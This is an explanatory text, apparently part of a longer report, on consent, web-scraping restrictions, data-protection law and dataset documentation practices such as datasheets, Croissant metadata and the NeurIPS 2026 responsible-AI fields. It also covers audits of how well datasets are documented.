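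The team bought 28,703 images from three suppliers for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each, and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total was roughly $74 for each image the team kept, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at various times. A collection the size of CommonPool would cost about $138 billion at $10.75 an image, and about $14 billion even at the $1.08 that an earlier project, GeoDE, paid for pictures of objects.

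FHIBE is therefore only a partial answer to the argument from scale. It shows that researchers can test vision systems without scraping strangers' faces, which was the usual practice, but not that anyone could train a large model this way. Xiang and colleagues say that suitable methods still need research. The images are also less varied than scraped ones, and people are usually close to the camera and in the centre of the frame. Models scored better on FHIBE than on scraped datasets for many tasks, so a developer who tests only on FHIBE may overestimate how well a system handles ordinary photographs.

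Andrews and colleagues suggest cheaper ways to give people control over their data after it is collected. One is dynamic consent, in which participants use an online account to approve all uses or decide case by case. Another is a board of participants that decides on their behalf. Andrews and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, a simple way to withdraw, including one for people without internet access. Creators can offer these options only if they know who is in the dataset, so they have to plan for them before collecting data.

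### Websites that withdraw permission

Website operators can refuse scraping on a larger scale than individuals can. Most use robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a site crawlers (programs that copy web pages) may visit. The convention dates from the mid-1990s and works only if the people who run crawlers choose to follow it.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how these permissions changed. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who audit training data, studied C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large text datasets. The researchers took the 2,000 websites that supplied the most text to each dataset, about 3,950 in total after removing duplicates, and a random sample of 10,000 others. They used the Internet Archive's stored copies to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They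 counted text as restricted by robots.txt if its website completely barred at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer or a web archive.

| What the researchers counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all text in the three datasets that robots.txt restricts (Longpre and colleagues) | About 1% (mid-2023) | 5–7% (April 2024) |
| The same, among the largest sources | Under 3% (April 2023) | 20–33% (April 2024) |

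Terms of service were stricter, restricting between 45% and 55% of the text, and they often conflicted with sites' robots.txt files. Many sites prohibited crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt file to signal this to crawlers. Others blocked a crawler name that Anthropic does not recognise but did not block its real crawler.

Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt would restrict another 2–4% of the text by April 2025. Later figures count websites rather than text, so they cannot confirm this forecast. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that by August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites and 25.2% of the top thousand completely blocked OpenAI's training crawler. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites a study that found that rules against AI crawlers surged at first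 and then grew more slowly, and that a small but rising number of sites invite AI crawlers.

These studies measure the wishes of website operators. A forum's operator could block or admit every AI crawler against the wishes of the forum's members. A lack of restrictions on a site does not express consent either, and Longpre and colleagues do not claim that it does.

Website operators also tend to refuse only after their text has been collected. C4 dates from April 2019, about four years before most of the new restrictions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages taken from Common Crawl. They found that by August 2025, sites were blocking Common Crawl from the pages that supplied over 20% of the text collected before 2024, though that text is still in the dataset.

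Following these rules is also voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed them. But according to *terms.txt* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare found the AI search firm Perplexity using undeclared crawlers on sites that had blocked its declared one.

A site that blocks Common Crawl to keep its text from AI companies also keeps it from academics who use that archive. Blocking also changes the mix of sources that remain, since 55.4% of news outlets rated high for factual accuracy blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Longpre and colleagues propose letting site operators specify permitted uses instead of listing crawlers by name. Cloudflare has since introduced a robots.txt line that does roughly this, with separate preferences for search, for AI systems' use of a page as input, and for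 training, but none for academic research.

### European data-protection law

The GDPR requires a lawful basis for processing personal data, and consent is one of six, so it is not always compulsory. A photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that can identify the person. Andrews and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they write that images containing faces are biometric data and need consent under the GDPR.

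Organisations that scrape data without asking for consent usually rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to weigh their own reasons against the effects on people and what those people could reasonably expect. Hong and colleagues doubt that CommonPool would pass this test. Even if the forum member counts as having made her own illness public, that does not extend to her son, so using his health information would need a further justification, such as explicit consent.

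The GDPR is less strict about research. It generally treats research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, and EU or national law can permit research on health data if there are safeguards. Researchers must normally notify the people whose data they hold, but may publish a general notice instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. They can also refuse to erase data if erasing it would seriously impair the research. Removing one post out of 200,000 would rarely do that, so the member who deleted her post would have a strong claim against the team.

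In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package that Rijo describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), their text would state explicitly that organisations may use personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its legality is disputed. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states want to keep the current definition of personal data, so a public post that can be traced to a person would still count as personal data.

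The privacy group noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* that the member states' position creates massive loopholes. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and Parliament and the member states must then negotiate a final text with the Commission.

### Authority over a group's data

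Consent and data-protection law both deal mainly with individuals, but some data concerns a whole people. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published the CARE principles for Indigenous data governance:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** they should decide how others collect, share and use it.
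- **Responsibility:** those who work with the data should show how it supports Indigenous self-determination, and build the skills of the communities concerned.
- **Ethics:** the communities' own values should determine what counts as a harm or a benefit, including in future uses.

The principles are a response to the open-data movement, under whose FAIR principles researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Those goals don't cover who benefits from the data. A recording of an endangered language could meet all four even if a foreign company used it to build a translation service and sold that service to the language's speakers.

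A dispute in Arizona shows why individual consent may not be enough. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who understood the project was about diabetes. The consent forms referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. The findings concerned all Havasupai, so they also affected members who had never given blood. In 2010 the university agreed to return the remaining samples and pay $700,000 to 41 members.

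Individuals and their communities can disagree about consent. A speaker may want to donate her recordings to an open speech dataset while her community's council wants to keep control of the language, or a council may approve a project that a member wants no part in. It may also be unclear who speaks for the group, especially for members who live elsewhere or disagree with its leaders.

Even when a council approves a project, researchers should ask each person, because a group's permission cannot make someone's participation voluntary. The speaker who wants to donate is a harder case. Her account of her own childhood seems hers to give, but a ceremonial song she learned from others does not, and a dataset creator who cannot tell the two apart should ask the community before recording. The health forum has no body like the council. Its moderators could warn the team about harms that outsiders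 would miss, but the members never authorized the moderators to consent for them.

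## Documentation: what a dataset's record should contain

A researcher who downloads the forum dataset needs the team's written record to learn whether anyone asked the members' permission, what the filter dropped and who chose the mood labels, because the posts don't show this.

Documentation has two purposes, both described in *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020). It should prompt a dataset's creators to reflect on their assumptions and on possible harms, and it should give users enough information to choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it.

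A dataset's record should describe the data and prompt the team to reflect on its choices, but it can do the first without the second. A record written after the team has collected the data may describe them perfectly, but it comes too late to change how they were collected. A program can count posts and missing values more accurately than a person can, but running it requires no reflection. Gebru and colleagues therefore advise against automating documentation, because a team that answers the questions by hand may change its plans.

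*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly distinguishes the effects of writing a record from the effects of publishing it. The effects of writing would occur even if the organisation threw the record away. For example, staff who gather the facts about a sensitive dataset may realise that they need to remove more identifying details. Gathering those facts also carries a risk, because staff may learn enough to work out who is in the dataset.

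Designers of documentation tools have disagreed about which purpose matters most. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications, 51 of which proposed a tool or format. Some designers wanted creators to reflect, some wanted users to be able to scrutinise a dataset quickly, and others wanted to repair the poor records of data already in circulation. One team that shortened the datasheet dropped the questions meant to provoke reflection. Only two of the 51 proposals described asking the people who would use the format for their views and then building those views into the design.

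### The datasheet, section by section

Gebru and colleagues took the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They circulated a draft in March 2018 and spent about a year refining the questions. The 2020 version has more than 50, in seven sections that roughly follow the life of a dataset. They recommend that creators read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer each section when they reach that stage.

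**Motivation** covers why the dataset exists and who paid for it. If an insurer had funded the forum project, users would find out here.

**Composition** is the longest section. One of its questions is whether anyone could identify individuals from the dataset, either directly or by combining it with other data. To answer this, the forum team has to search the web for some sentences from the posts.

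The **Collection process** questions cover ethical review, how much the data collectors were paid, whether the people described in the data consented, and, if they did, the exact wording they agreed to. A team that can quote only the forum's terms of service will see that they say little about research.

Under **preprocessing, cleaning and labelling**, the creators state whether they kept the raw data. Keeping it lets them correct a bad filter later, but for a dataset drawn from a health forum, it also means storing usernames that the published version leaves out.

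Under **Uses**, the team states whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. The team could name insurance decisions here, but only if it had foreseen that use.

**Distribution** asks whether third parties have placed restrictions on the data. The forum's operator may have done so in its terms.

The **maintenance** questions cover whether the creators will update the dataset, for instance by deleting entries, and how they will tell users. This matters to a member who has deleted her post from the forum, because the dataset may still contain it.

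An early version of the datasheet had a separate section on legal and ethical matters. When Gebru and colleagues tried it with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid these questions if they were grouped together, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about compliance with questions of fact. Creators now state whether and how they notified people, rather than whether they obeyed privacy law. This was a good change, because a student can say whether she notified anyone, and a reader who knows the law can judge whether she complied.

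A datasheet is the creators' own account of their dataset. Gebru and colleagues say that it does not prove what the dataset contains, and they do not intend it for tracking provenance or versions. They concede that writing one takes time and may expose an organisation to legal risk, so a cautious one has a reason to keep the answers short.

### Data statements, labels and cards

Other formats sacrifice some of the datasheet's breadth for detail or speed.

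Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for text and speech in 2018. A data statement describes the variety of language in the data, who spoke or wrote it, and who labelled it. Gebru and colleagues accept that their general questions may miss details such as the labellers' native language. In the forum dataset this could matter a lot, because a worker who learned English at school may read a sarcastic post differently from one who grew up speaking it.

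The dataset nutrition label, from the same year, is meant for quick checks. Its designers wanted data specialists to scan missing values, summary statistics and correlations, then reject or repair an unsuitable dataset before training a model on it. This works better for a table of loan applications than for 200,000 posts, where the number of missing values is almost irrelevant.

Google published its first data card with Open Images, a large collection of labelled pictures. Gebru and colleagues call the card a lightweight datasheet. Google's researchers later developed data cards into a fuller format, arranged in layers so that a manager can read just the summary and an engineer can continue to the details.

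A Hugging Face dataset card is the page visitors see when they open a dataset on the site. It starts with a block of fixed tags, such as language and licence, which the site uses for search filters. Below the tags, uploaders can write free prose under suggested headings or leave it out. Most people who download a dataset from Hugging Face will see its card, whereas only people who open a paper will see a datasheet in its appendix.

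### From prose to Croissant

Suppose a doctor wants to find every NeurIPS dataset that contains health information and carries a warning against clinical use. If the records are written in prose, she has to read hundreds of them, because teams use different terms for health data, such as "medical" or "patient-reported", and put the warning in different places, such as an appendix or the dataset card. A team that puts it in both may update only one. A program can search for these terms, but if it finds none, she can't tell whether the team checked for health data or never looked.

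The Croissant format gives each piece of information about a dataset a fixed name and place. Croissant files are written in JSON-LD, a text format that stores values under labels and links those labels to shared definitions. According to Dublin Core, which maintains metadata standards, web pages can include these files the same way they include data from Schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines already read.

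The core fields form three layers. The first identifies the dataset by its name, web address and licence. The second lists its files. For the forum dataset, it would give the address and format of a file called posts.csv. The third describes the records inside the files. The forum dataset would have a set of records called "posts", with one field for the text and another for the mood, each tied to a column. A program can use this information to download the file, find the right columns and pass the posts to a model, without anyone writing special code for the dataset.

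Croissant's core fields record almost nothing about whose posts a dataset contains. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) therefore adds 20 responsible AI (RAI) fields. Its designers compared existing formats and adopted what Croissant lacked. Hugging Face's documentation inspired the fields for biases, limitations and social impact, and some of the fields on data collection came from Kaggle's. Others cover annotator demographics, the number of labels per item and the maintenance plan.

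Most of the RAI fields hold free text, so Croissant makes answers easy to find and compare but doesn't improve their quality. For example, the field for the type of data collection should contain a method, such as "Surveys" or "Web Scraping". In the specification's own worked example, a set of satellite images of burnt land, that field instead gives the number and size of the images. A program that checks only whether the field contains text would accept this answer.

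Version 1.1 of the Croissant format appeared on 29 January 2026. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) says that this version adds a machine-readable record of provenance, based on the existing web standard PROV-O, and usage policies that software can enforce. A policy could, for example, forbid using a dataset for insurance. But software will block that use only if its developers have built in the check and the insurer is honest about its purpose.

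### The NeurIPS rule for 2026

*Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) explains the responsible AI (RAI) fields that the track's chairs added for 2026. They chose a minimal set with the Croissant RAI team.

The rule covers every submission that introduces a new dataset, including a synthetic one. According to the track's FAQ (NeurIPS, 2026), a paper that only reuses public datasets needs no file, and a paper with several new datasets needs one for each.

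In the hosting guidelines from NeurIPS (2026), the core required fields are the dataset's name, web address, licence, files and record structure, plus technical entries such as the Croissant version. Each file needs an identifier, an address and a format. Each set of records needs an identifier and at least one field, with its data type and source. Authors may omit the record structure if Croissant cannot handle their file type.

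There are eight required RAI fields:

- **Data limitations** (`rai:dataLimitations`): gaps in coverage or quality, and uses the authors advise against.
- **Data biases** (`rai:dataBiases`): groups or situations that the data over- or under-represents, and how this may affect a model.
- **Personal or sensitive information** (`rai:personalSensitiveInformation`): details such as health, age, religion or location.
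- **Data use cases** (`rai:dataUseCases`): what the data measures, the evidence that it does so, and the uses for which the authors have or have not tested it.
- **Social impact** (`rai:dataSocialImpact`): likely benefits, risks of misuse and any precautions.
- **Synthetic data** (`rai:hasSyntheticData`): true or false.
- **Source datasets** (`prov:wasDerivedFrom`): the addresses of any datasets from which this one comes.
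- **Provenance activities** (`prov:wasGeneratedBy`): how people or software collected, cleaned and labelled the data.

The answers must appear in the Croissant file itself. If the format cannot express something, such as an equation, the field may refer to a section of the paper. NeurIPS also asks authors to mention these topics briefly in the main part of the paper, so that readers know where to find the details.

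The four preferred hosts (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse) automatically generate a Croissant file with only the core fields filled in. Authors have to add the eight RAI answers by hand or in an online editor. This suits both purposes of documentation, because software records the file addresses and data types, leaving authors to answer the questions that require thought.

Authors then run the file through the NeurIPS online validator, which checks that it is valid JSON, follows Croissant's structure and includes all the required RAI fields, and that a program can load records within a reasonable time. The hosting guidelines allow for some datasets failing the loading test. Authors had to upload the file and a link to the data to OpenReview, the submission site, along with their paper.

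The consequences of an omission depend on what is missing. NeurIPS (2026) reports in its reviewing guidelines that the organisers rejected submissions without review if they clearly lacked a valid Croissant file. They were less strict about the RAI fields. Under the hosting guidelines, leaving these out "may constitute grounds for rejection", while the chairs announced only that the gap would be flagged during review. Reviewers received an automated report on each file and had to judge the text without using a language model. They could let authors fix unclear wording during the discussion, but had to tell the area chair about serious gaps. Empty or placeholder text could lead to rejection without review.

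Authors must make an accepted paper's dataset public by the deadline for the final version, or NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference.

Consent and maintenance, both covered in the datasheet, have no field of their own among the eight. NeurIPS does use its online form for completing the fields, the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, to ask authors for the legal and ethical basis for including personal information and, for medical data, the outcome of any ethics review. But an author could cite a law without mentioning that nobody asked the people concerned for their consent. The RAI specification has a field for maintenance, but NeurIPS left it out of its minimum, so a team can complete the whole form without naming anyone who will answer a removal request.

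### A record for the forum dataset

The table below gives two sets of answers for the forum dataset. The details on the right are as imaginary as the forum.

| Field | Vague answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data limitations | The data may not generalise to all settings. | All posts are in English and come from one forum, mainly for people with long-term illnesses. A label records how one crowdworker read a post, which may differ from how the writer felt. Do not use the data to diagnose anyone or set insurance terms. |
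| Data biases | The dataset may contain demographic bias. | A tenth of the members wrote 60% of the posts. Workers could choose only "happy", "sad" or "angry". We asked patients to relabel 500 posts, and they disagreed with the original label on 155, often because the worker had missed sarcasm. |
| Personal or sensitive information | All data is anonymised. | Posts describe illnesses, medication and relatives, including children. We removed usernames, but searching for a sentence led us to the original post in 120 of 200 attempts. We did not ask members for consent, and our ethics board said that the project did not need review. |
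| Data use cases | Sentiment analysis and other research. | Testing whether a model reproduces crowdworkers' mood labels on this forum. We have not tested the data for other forums, for detecting suicide risk or for following one person over time. |
| Social impact | The dataset will advance research on mental health. | It may help moderators find posts that need a reply. An insurer could use it to infer illness from a person's writing, and our open licence allows this. |
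| Provenance activities | We collected posts and annotated them. | A program copied all public posts between 3 and 9 March 2025, and we deleted those under five words. Forty workers in two countries labelled about 5,000 posts each for $9 an hour. Each post has one label, so we cannot report how often workers agreed. |

The remaining two fields are short. The dataset contains no synthetic data, and its source is the forum.

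Nearly everything in the middle column would also be true of many other datasets, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. The NeurIPS editor gives the sentence about demographic bias as an example of what not to write. It calls for the actual distribution instead, such as where the annotators lived and how much education they had.

To write the right-hand answer about bias, the team had to find patients to relabel 500 posts. The patients disagreed with 31% of the original labels. A user who knows this can decide to discard the labels and keep the text, or to treat small differences between two models' scores as meaningless. A language model that had read the paper could imitate the style of this answer, but it could not measure the disagreement without the patients' labels.

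The statement "All data is anonymised" is false if a search finds the original post in 60% of attempts, and it may persuade a careful user to pass the data on. A useful answer gives the remaining risk as a number. It also states that nobody asked the members, although the form does not directly require this.

Answering the question about social impact helps the team that made the dataset more than it helps the dataset's users. A team that has to write that its open licence allows a harmful use will probably reconsider the licence. But the form, like conference ethics review, comes too late for the team to collect its data from a different forum. Following Gebru and colleagues' advice to read the questions before collecting data would avoid this problem.

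A fuller answer is sometimes more dangerous, for instance if it names the forum. Amironesei and Dunietz describe this as a trade-off between informativeness and "judiciousness", their term for leaving out whatever is private or unnecessary. In this case, because the search test still succeeds so often, withholding the name would protect few people until the team paraphrased the posts or restricted access to them.

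Both sets of answers would pass the validator, since it tests whether the fields are present. Only a reviewer can tell them apart, and some reviewers hold stated limitations against authors, as one dataset creator complained to Orr and Crawford. Under the 2026 reviewing guidelines, reviewers should reward authors for being open about limitations. If reviewers ignore this advice, it makes sense for an ambitious student to give the answers in the middle column.

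### What public rules ask for

Governments have begun to ask for similar information, though mostly from companies that sell or release AI systems.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Is the record public? | Is research exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Authors who submit a new dataset | Yes, once NeurIPS accepts the paper | No, it is a rule for research |
| NIST draft standard | Nobody, since adoption is voluntary | Yes | No exemption, and no obligation |
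| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | No, but authorities can ask for it | Yes, if the system is solely for research |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Yes, as a summary | Yes, if the model is solely for research |
| California's training-data law | Developers who offer generative AI to Californians | Yes, as a summary | No, but a system must be open to the public to be covered |

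**The NIST draft** began with NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), which asked reviewers how much of a template should be compulsory. In the July 2026 draft, the basic template for datasets has seven fields, covering identification, intended use, usage rights, composition and provenance, evaluation, maintenance, and governance. Only identification is required, so a team could claim to conform to the basic template with a record that identifies the dataset and contains nothing else.

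The draft also offers a default profile, a version of the template with subfields and stricter conditions. It requires a record to mention personally identifiable information if the dataset is known to contain any, which gives teams a reason not to look for it. The profile recommends describing the consent procedure only when the collection method would have required informed consent. The forum team's board saw no need for review, so the team could treat that field as optional. The 2020 datasheet is more probing in these respects because it includes a direct question about whether people consented.

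The profile has stricter requirements for known dangers. If someone has publicly traced harm to a dataset or to similar ones, the record must include a risk analysis, which should cover illegal material such as child sexual abuse images where relevant. A new web-scale image collection would meet this condition because harm has been publicly traced to LAION-5B, a similar dataset.

NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026. It plans to submit a revised version to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work, where the text could change again. The draft covers datasets and models but leaves out complete AI systems, because NIST considers documentation practice at that level less mature. After reading the outline, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on systems, according to CADE's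 *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must follow suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and check it for biases and gaps. For personal data, these practices must cover the original purpose of collection. An annex adds that the system's technical documentation should include "datasheets" describing where the training data came from and how the provider selected and labelled it. Regulators can demand this documentation, but providers need not publish it.

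The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. An insurer that built such a system from the forum dataset would need to know how the team had collected and labelled the posts, and it would not find this in the middle column of the table above. The team would have no duty under Article 10, because publishing a dataset does not count as providing a high-risk system. The Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research.

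Under the 2024 text of the Act, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, possibly until December 2027, so the original date may no longer apply.

Under **Article 53**, providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. This duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Free and open-source models are exempt from some other duties but not from this one. The exemption for pure research applies here too.

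In the Commission's template for the summary, providers list the main types of source, including public datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. For scraped material, larger providers list the top 10% of website domains by the amount of content taken. A forum member might therefore learn that a company had scraped her forum, if the forum made the list, but not whether her own post was included.

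**California's training-data transparency law** (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers only developers who make generative AI systems or services available to the public in California, free or paid, although Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues describe it as applying to all AI developers. The law includes systems released or substantially changed since January 2022, but exempts those used solely for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence.

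Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data on their website. The summary must cover 12 points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the period of collection, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Several points need only a yes or no. A company that trained a chatbot on the forum posts and a company whose only personal data was a list of authors' names would both have to state that their data included personal information.

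The law has no exemption for universities. The forum team would probably have to publish a summary if it trained a chatbot on the posts and let the public in California use it for free, but it would not have to if it released only the 200,000 posts.

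## Whether datasets are documented, and whether it helps

Conferences, standards bodies and legislators ask for records of datasets because they expect those records to change how people make and use data. They assume that creators write the records, that the records are complete and accurate, and that users read them and can act on what they learn. Researchers have often counted records and looked for gaps in them, but they have seldom checked a record against the data and have hardly ever watched anyone use one.

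### How many creators write a record

Most datasets on Hugging Face, an open host, had no text on their dataset cards as of 16 March 2023. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 24,065 datasets there. About 58% had a file for a card, but nearly half of those files were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had any text on their card.

Datasets with text on their card accounted for 95.0% of all downloads, and 82 datasets accounted for 80%. The first premise therefore holds for the typical download, though not for the typical upload. The number of datasets on the site was doubling every 18 weeks at the time, so these shares may have changed a great deal since.

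The NeurIPS dataset track has always required some documentation, and two audits examined work it published from 2021 to 2023. In their final round, Bhardwaj and colleagues applied their archival rubric, which by then had 18 elements, to 30 randomly chosen datasets, ten from each year. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) covers 238 papers, made up of every dataset paper from 2021 and 2022 and 80 of the 193 from 2023.

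| What the auditors counted | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured documentation of any kind (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | 80% | Not reported | 50% |
| Datasheets in the paper or its supplement (Wu and colleagues) | 48% | 62% | 53% |

The audits' rates nearly match for 2023 but differ by 32 percentage points for 2021, partly because the audits counted different kinds of documentation. Bhardwaj and colleagues accepted datasheets, data statements and similar formats. Wu and colleagues counted only datasheets, and missed any that a team had posted on the dataset's host, so they describe their rates as a possible lower bound.

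The smaller audit is also much noisier. It covered ten datasets a year, so a fall from 80% to 50% means that five had structured documentation instead of eight. A difference that large would turn up by chance roughly a quarter of the time even if the true rate had never changed. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the audits in 2021, because a random ten would include eight or more datasheets only about 4% of the time if the true rate were 48%. The wider definition probably contributes to that gap. Overall, about half of the track's dataset papers came with a datasheet, and there is no good evidence that the practice became more or less common.

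### What changed when NeurIPS made metadata compulsory

Before 2025, authors chose where to store their datasets. Wu and colleagues found 44 papers whose data was on a personal or laboratory website, 34 that used Zenodo, 33 that used GitHub and 32 that used Google Drive. Only 20 used Hugging Face and 8 used Kaggle. Cloud drives and personal websites have no place for structured metadata or a version history. For several datasets, the auditors found no address in the paper or its supplement and had to use a search engine.

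In 2025, the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track began requiring a lasting public host and a Croissant metadata file for datasets. NeurIPS reports that over 80% of accepted papers then used one of the four preferred hosts, such as Hugging Face, while 13% used their own or custom-built hosting. Some authors would have moved to Hugging Face anyway as it grew, but a shift this large would be hard to explain without the rule.

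Most submissions also included the required fields. Of the initial submissions, 11.9% lacked licence information, 4.9% a description, 3.5% a web address and fewer than 1% a name. Few submissions included the responsible AI (RAI) fields, which were still optional.

The core fields were compulsory, and the preferred hosts generate them automatically. The RAI fields were optional and took more work, so authors may have skipped them for either reason. The 2026 rule will help to separate the two explanations because it makes RAI answers compulsory but no easier. NeurIPS does not appear to have published results for 2026 yet. When it does, a sample of the answers will be more informative than the share of files with all eight fields, since vague answers also pass the validator.

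### How complete the records are

In the audit by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the median dataset met the minimum standard on 78% of the 18 elements in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023. The samples are again too small to establish a decline, and Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that they found no improvement, even though the track had tightened its requirements. Individual datasets ranged from 39% to 86%.

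Creators did best on matters any reviewer would ask about. All 30 datasets met the minimum for explaining their purpose and their suitability for the task, and 93% of ratings for collection, processing and labelling were passes. But none included a positionality statement, in which authors discuss how their backgrounds may have shaped the data. No creators measured the environmental footprint of making their dataset, although some datasets in the wider sample of 60 had billions of entries.

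Even without those two elements, which a reader may think don't belong in a dataset's record, a typical dataset from 2023 would have failed nearly a third of the minimum standards. Leaving them out would raise that year's median from 61% to 69%, and the best dataset would have passed almost everything.

The minimum standard was also fairly easy to meet. For example, a team that had taken screen captures from videos could pass on reliability by describing the videos. To meet the standard of excellence, it had to give other people a way to check the captures, such as access to the videos. The median dataset fully met the standard of excellence on 29% of the elements in 2021 and 13% in 2023.

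Every study found little discussion of ethics. Wu and colleagues found some reasoning about ethics, possible harms or broader impact in 96 of the 238 papers they reviewed (40%). Authors who discussed these issues wrote about removing faces and licence plates, samples drawn from one hospital or one group of college students, and misuse. They seldom considered what the people in the data were owed beyond the removal of their details. The 40% figure includes datasets from fields such as geography, where authors may have had less to disclose. That explanation does not apply to the 41 papers that used crowdworkers, 13 of which did not name the platform that supplied the workers.

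Yang and colleagues found that, among Hugging Face datasets with cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. But a section that has text can still contain very little. The section on biases, limitations and social impact made up 2.1% of the text on the top 100 cards, or about ten words in a card of 500. Hugging Face's own user study had found that limitations were the hardest part to write.

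The pattern persisted in August 2025, when *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,481 cards for datasets with an associated paper. It used a language model to sort and score the text, and found that the cards covered technical details well but privacy, legal matters and limitations poorly. Cards for datasets tagged as crowdsourced tended to be less complete than others (a correlation of −0.38), even though crowdsourced datasets involve more people to account for.

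Research papers give a rather different picture. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, took 602 papers about public datasets, mostly ones with many downloads on Hugging Face, and recorded which of 30 Croissant fields each paper documented. Human annotators checked the results for 102 of them:

| Information | Share of the 102 papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% |
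| Limitations | 95% |
| Biases | 74% |
| Social impact | 66% |
| Plan for maintenance | 51% |
| Demographics of the people who labelled the data | 43% |
| Personal or sensitive information | 30% |
| When the data was collected | 26% |
| Licence | 24% |

Nearly all of these papers discussed limitations, while cards devoted almost no space to them. Some of the information missing from cards is therefore in the papers, which many people who download the data will never open. Many teams put the licence on a card or website instead. Arda and colleagues ignored anything stated only there, so the 24% does not mean that three-quarters of the datasets had no licence. Wu and colleagues also checked the hosts, and failed to find a licence for only about one paper in seven.

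The 30% for sensitive information is harder to interpret, because some datasets contain nothing sensitive and a blank doesn't show whether the authors looked. The 102 papers are probably also better than average, since people chose them by hand. Among the other 500, which only a language model processed, the rates were 49% for biases and 42% for social impact.

### Whether the records are accurate

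These studies measured whether creators had written something, and sometimes how much, but not whether it was true. Most of these counts would have credited the forum team even if it had falsely claimed that its data was anonymised. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that documentation can oversimplify what a team did and can become box-ticking.

The evidence on whether documentation is accurate comes from investigations of single datasets. CommonPool's datasheet correctly warned of sensitive data, but it was not much use to users because it did not specify the kinds or the amount. Hong and colleagues discovered both by examining the images.

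Conference reviewers could catch errors, but some never open the data. NeurIPS surveyed reviewers after its 2025 decisions, and only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers answered. Of those, 11% had judged the dataset from the paper alone, and around 10% had trouble getting access, usually because of broken links or very large files. People who answer surveys are probably more diligent than those who don't, so the true share who skipped the data may be higher. An auditor could find out how common errors are by taking a random sample of datasets and testing two or three checkable statements from each record, such as the number of labels per item or the absence of names. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale.

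### Why creators write so little

Dataset documentation is scarce even though there are many formats for it. Of the 51 documentation tools that Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reviewed, 31 appeared between 2022 and 2024. They argue that the tools themselves put people off, mainly because they take so much work to use. (Their review swaps two attributions, crediting the Hugging Face study to Bhardwaj and colleagues and the NeurIPS audit to Yang and colleagues.)

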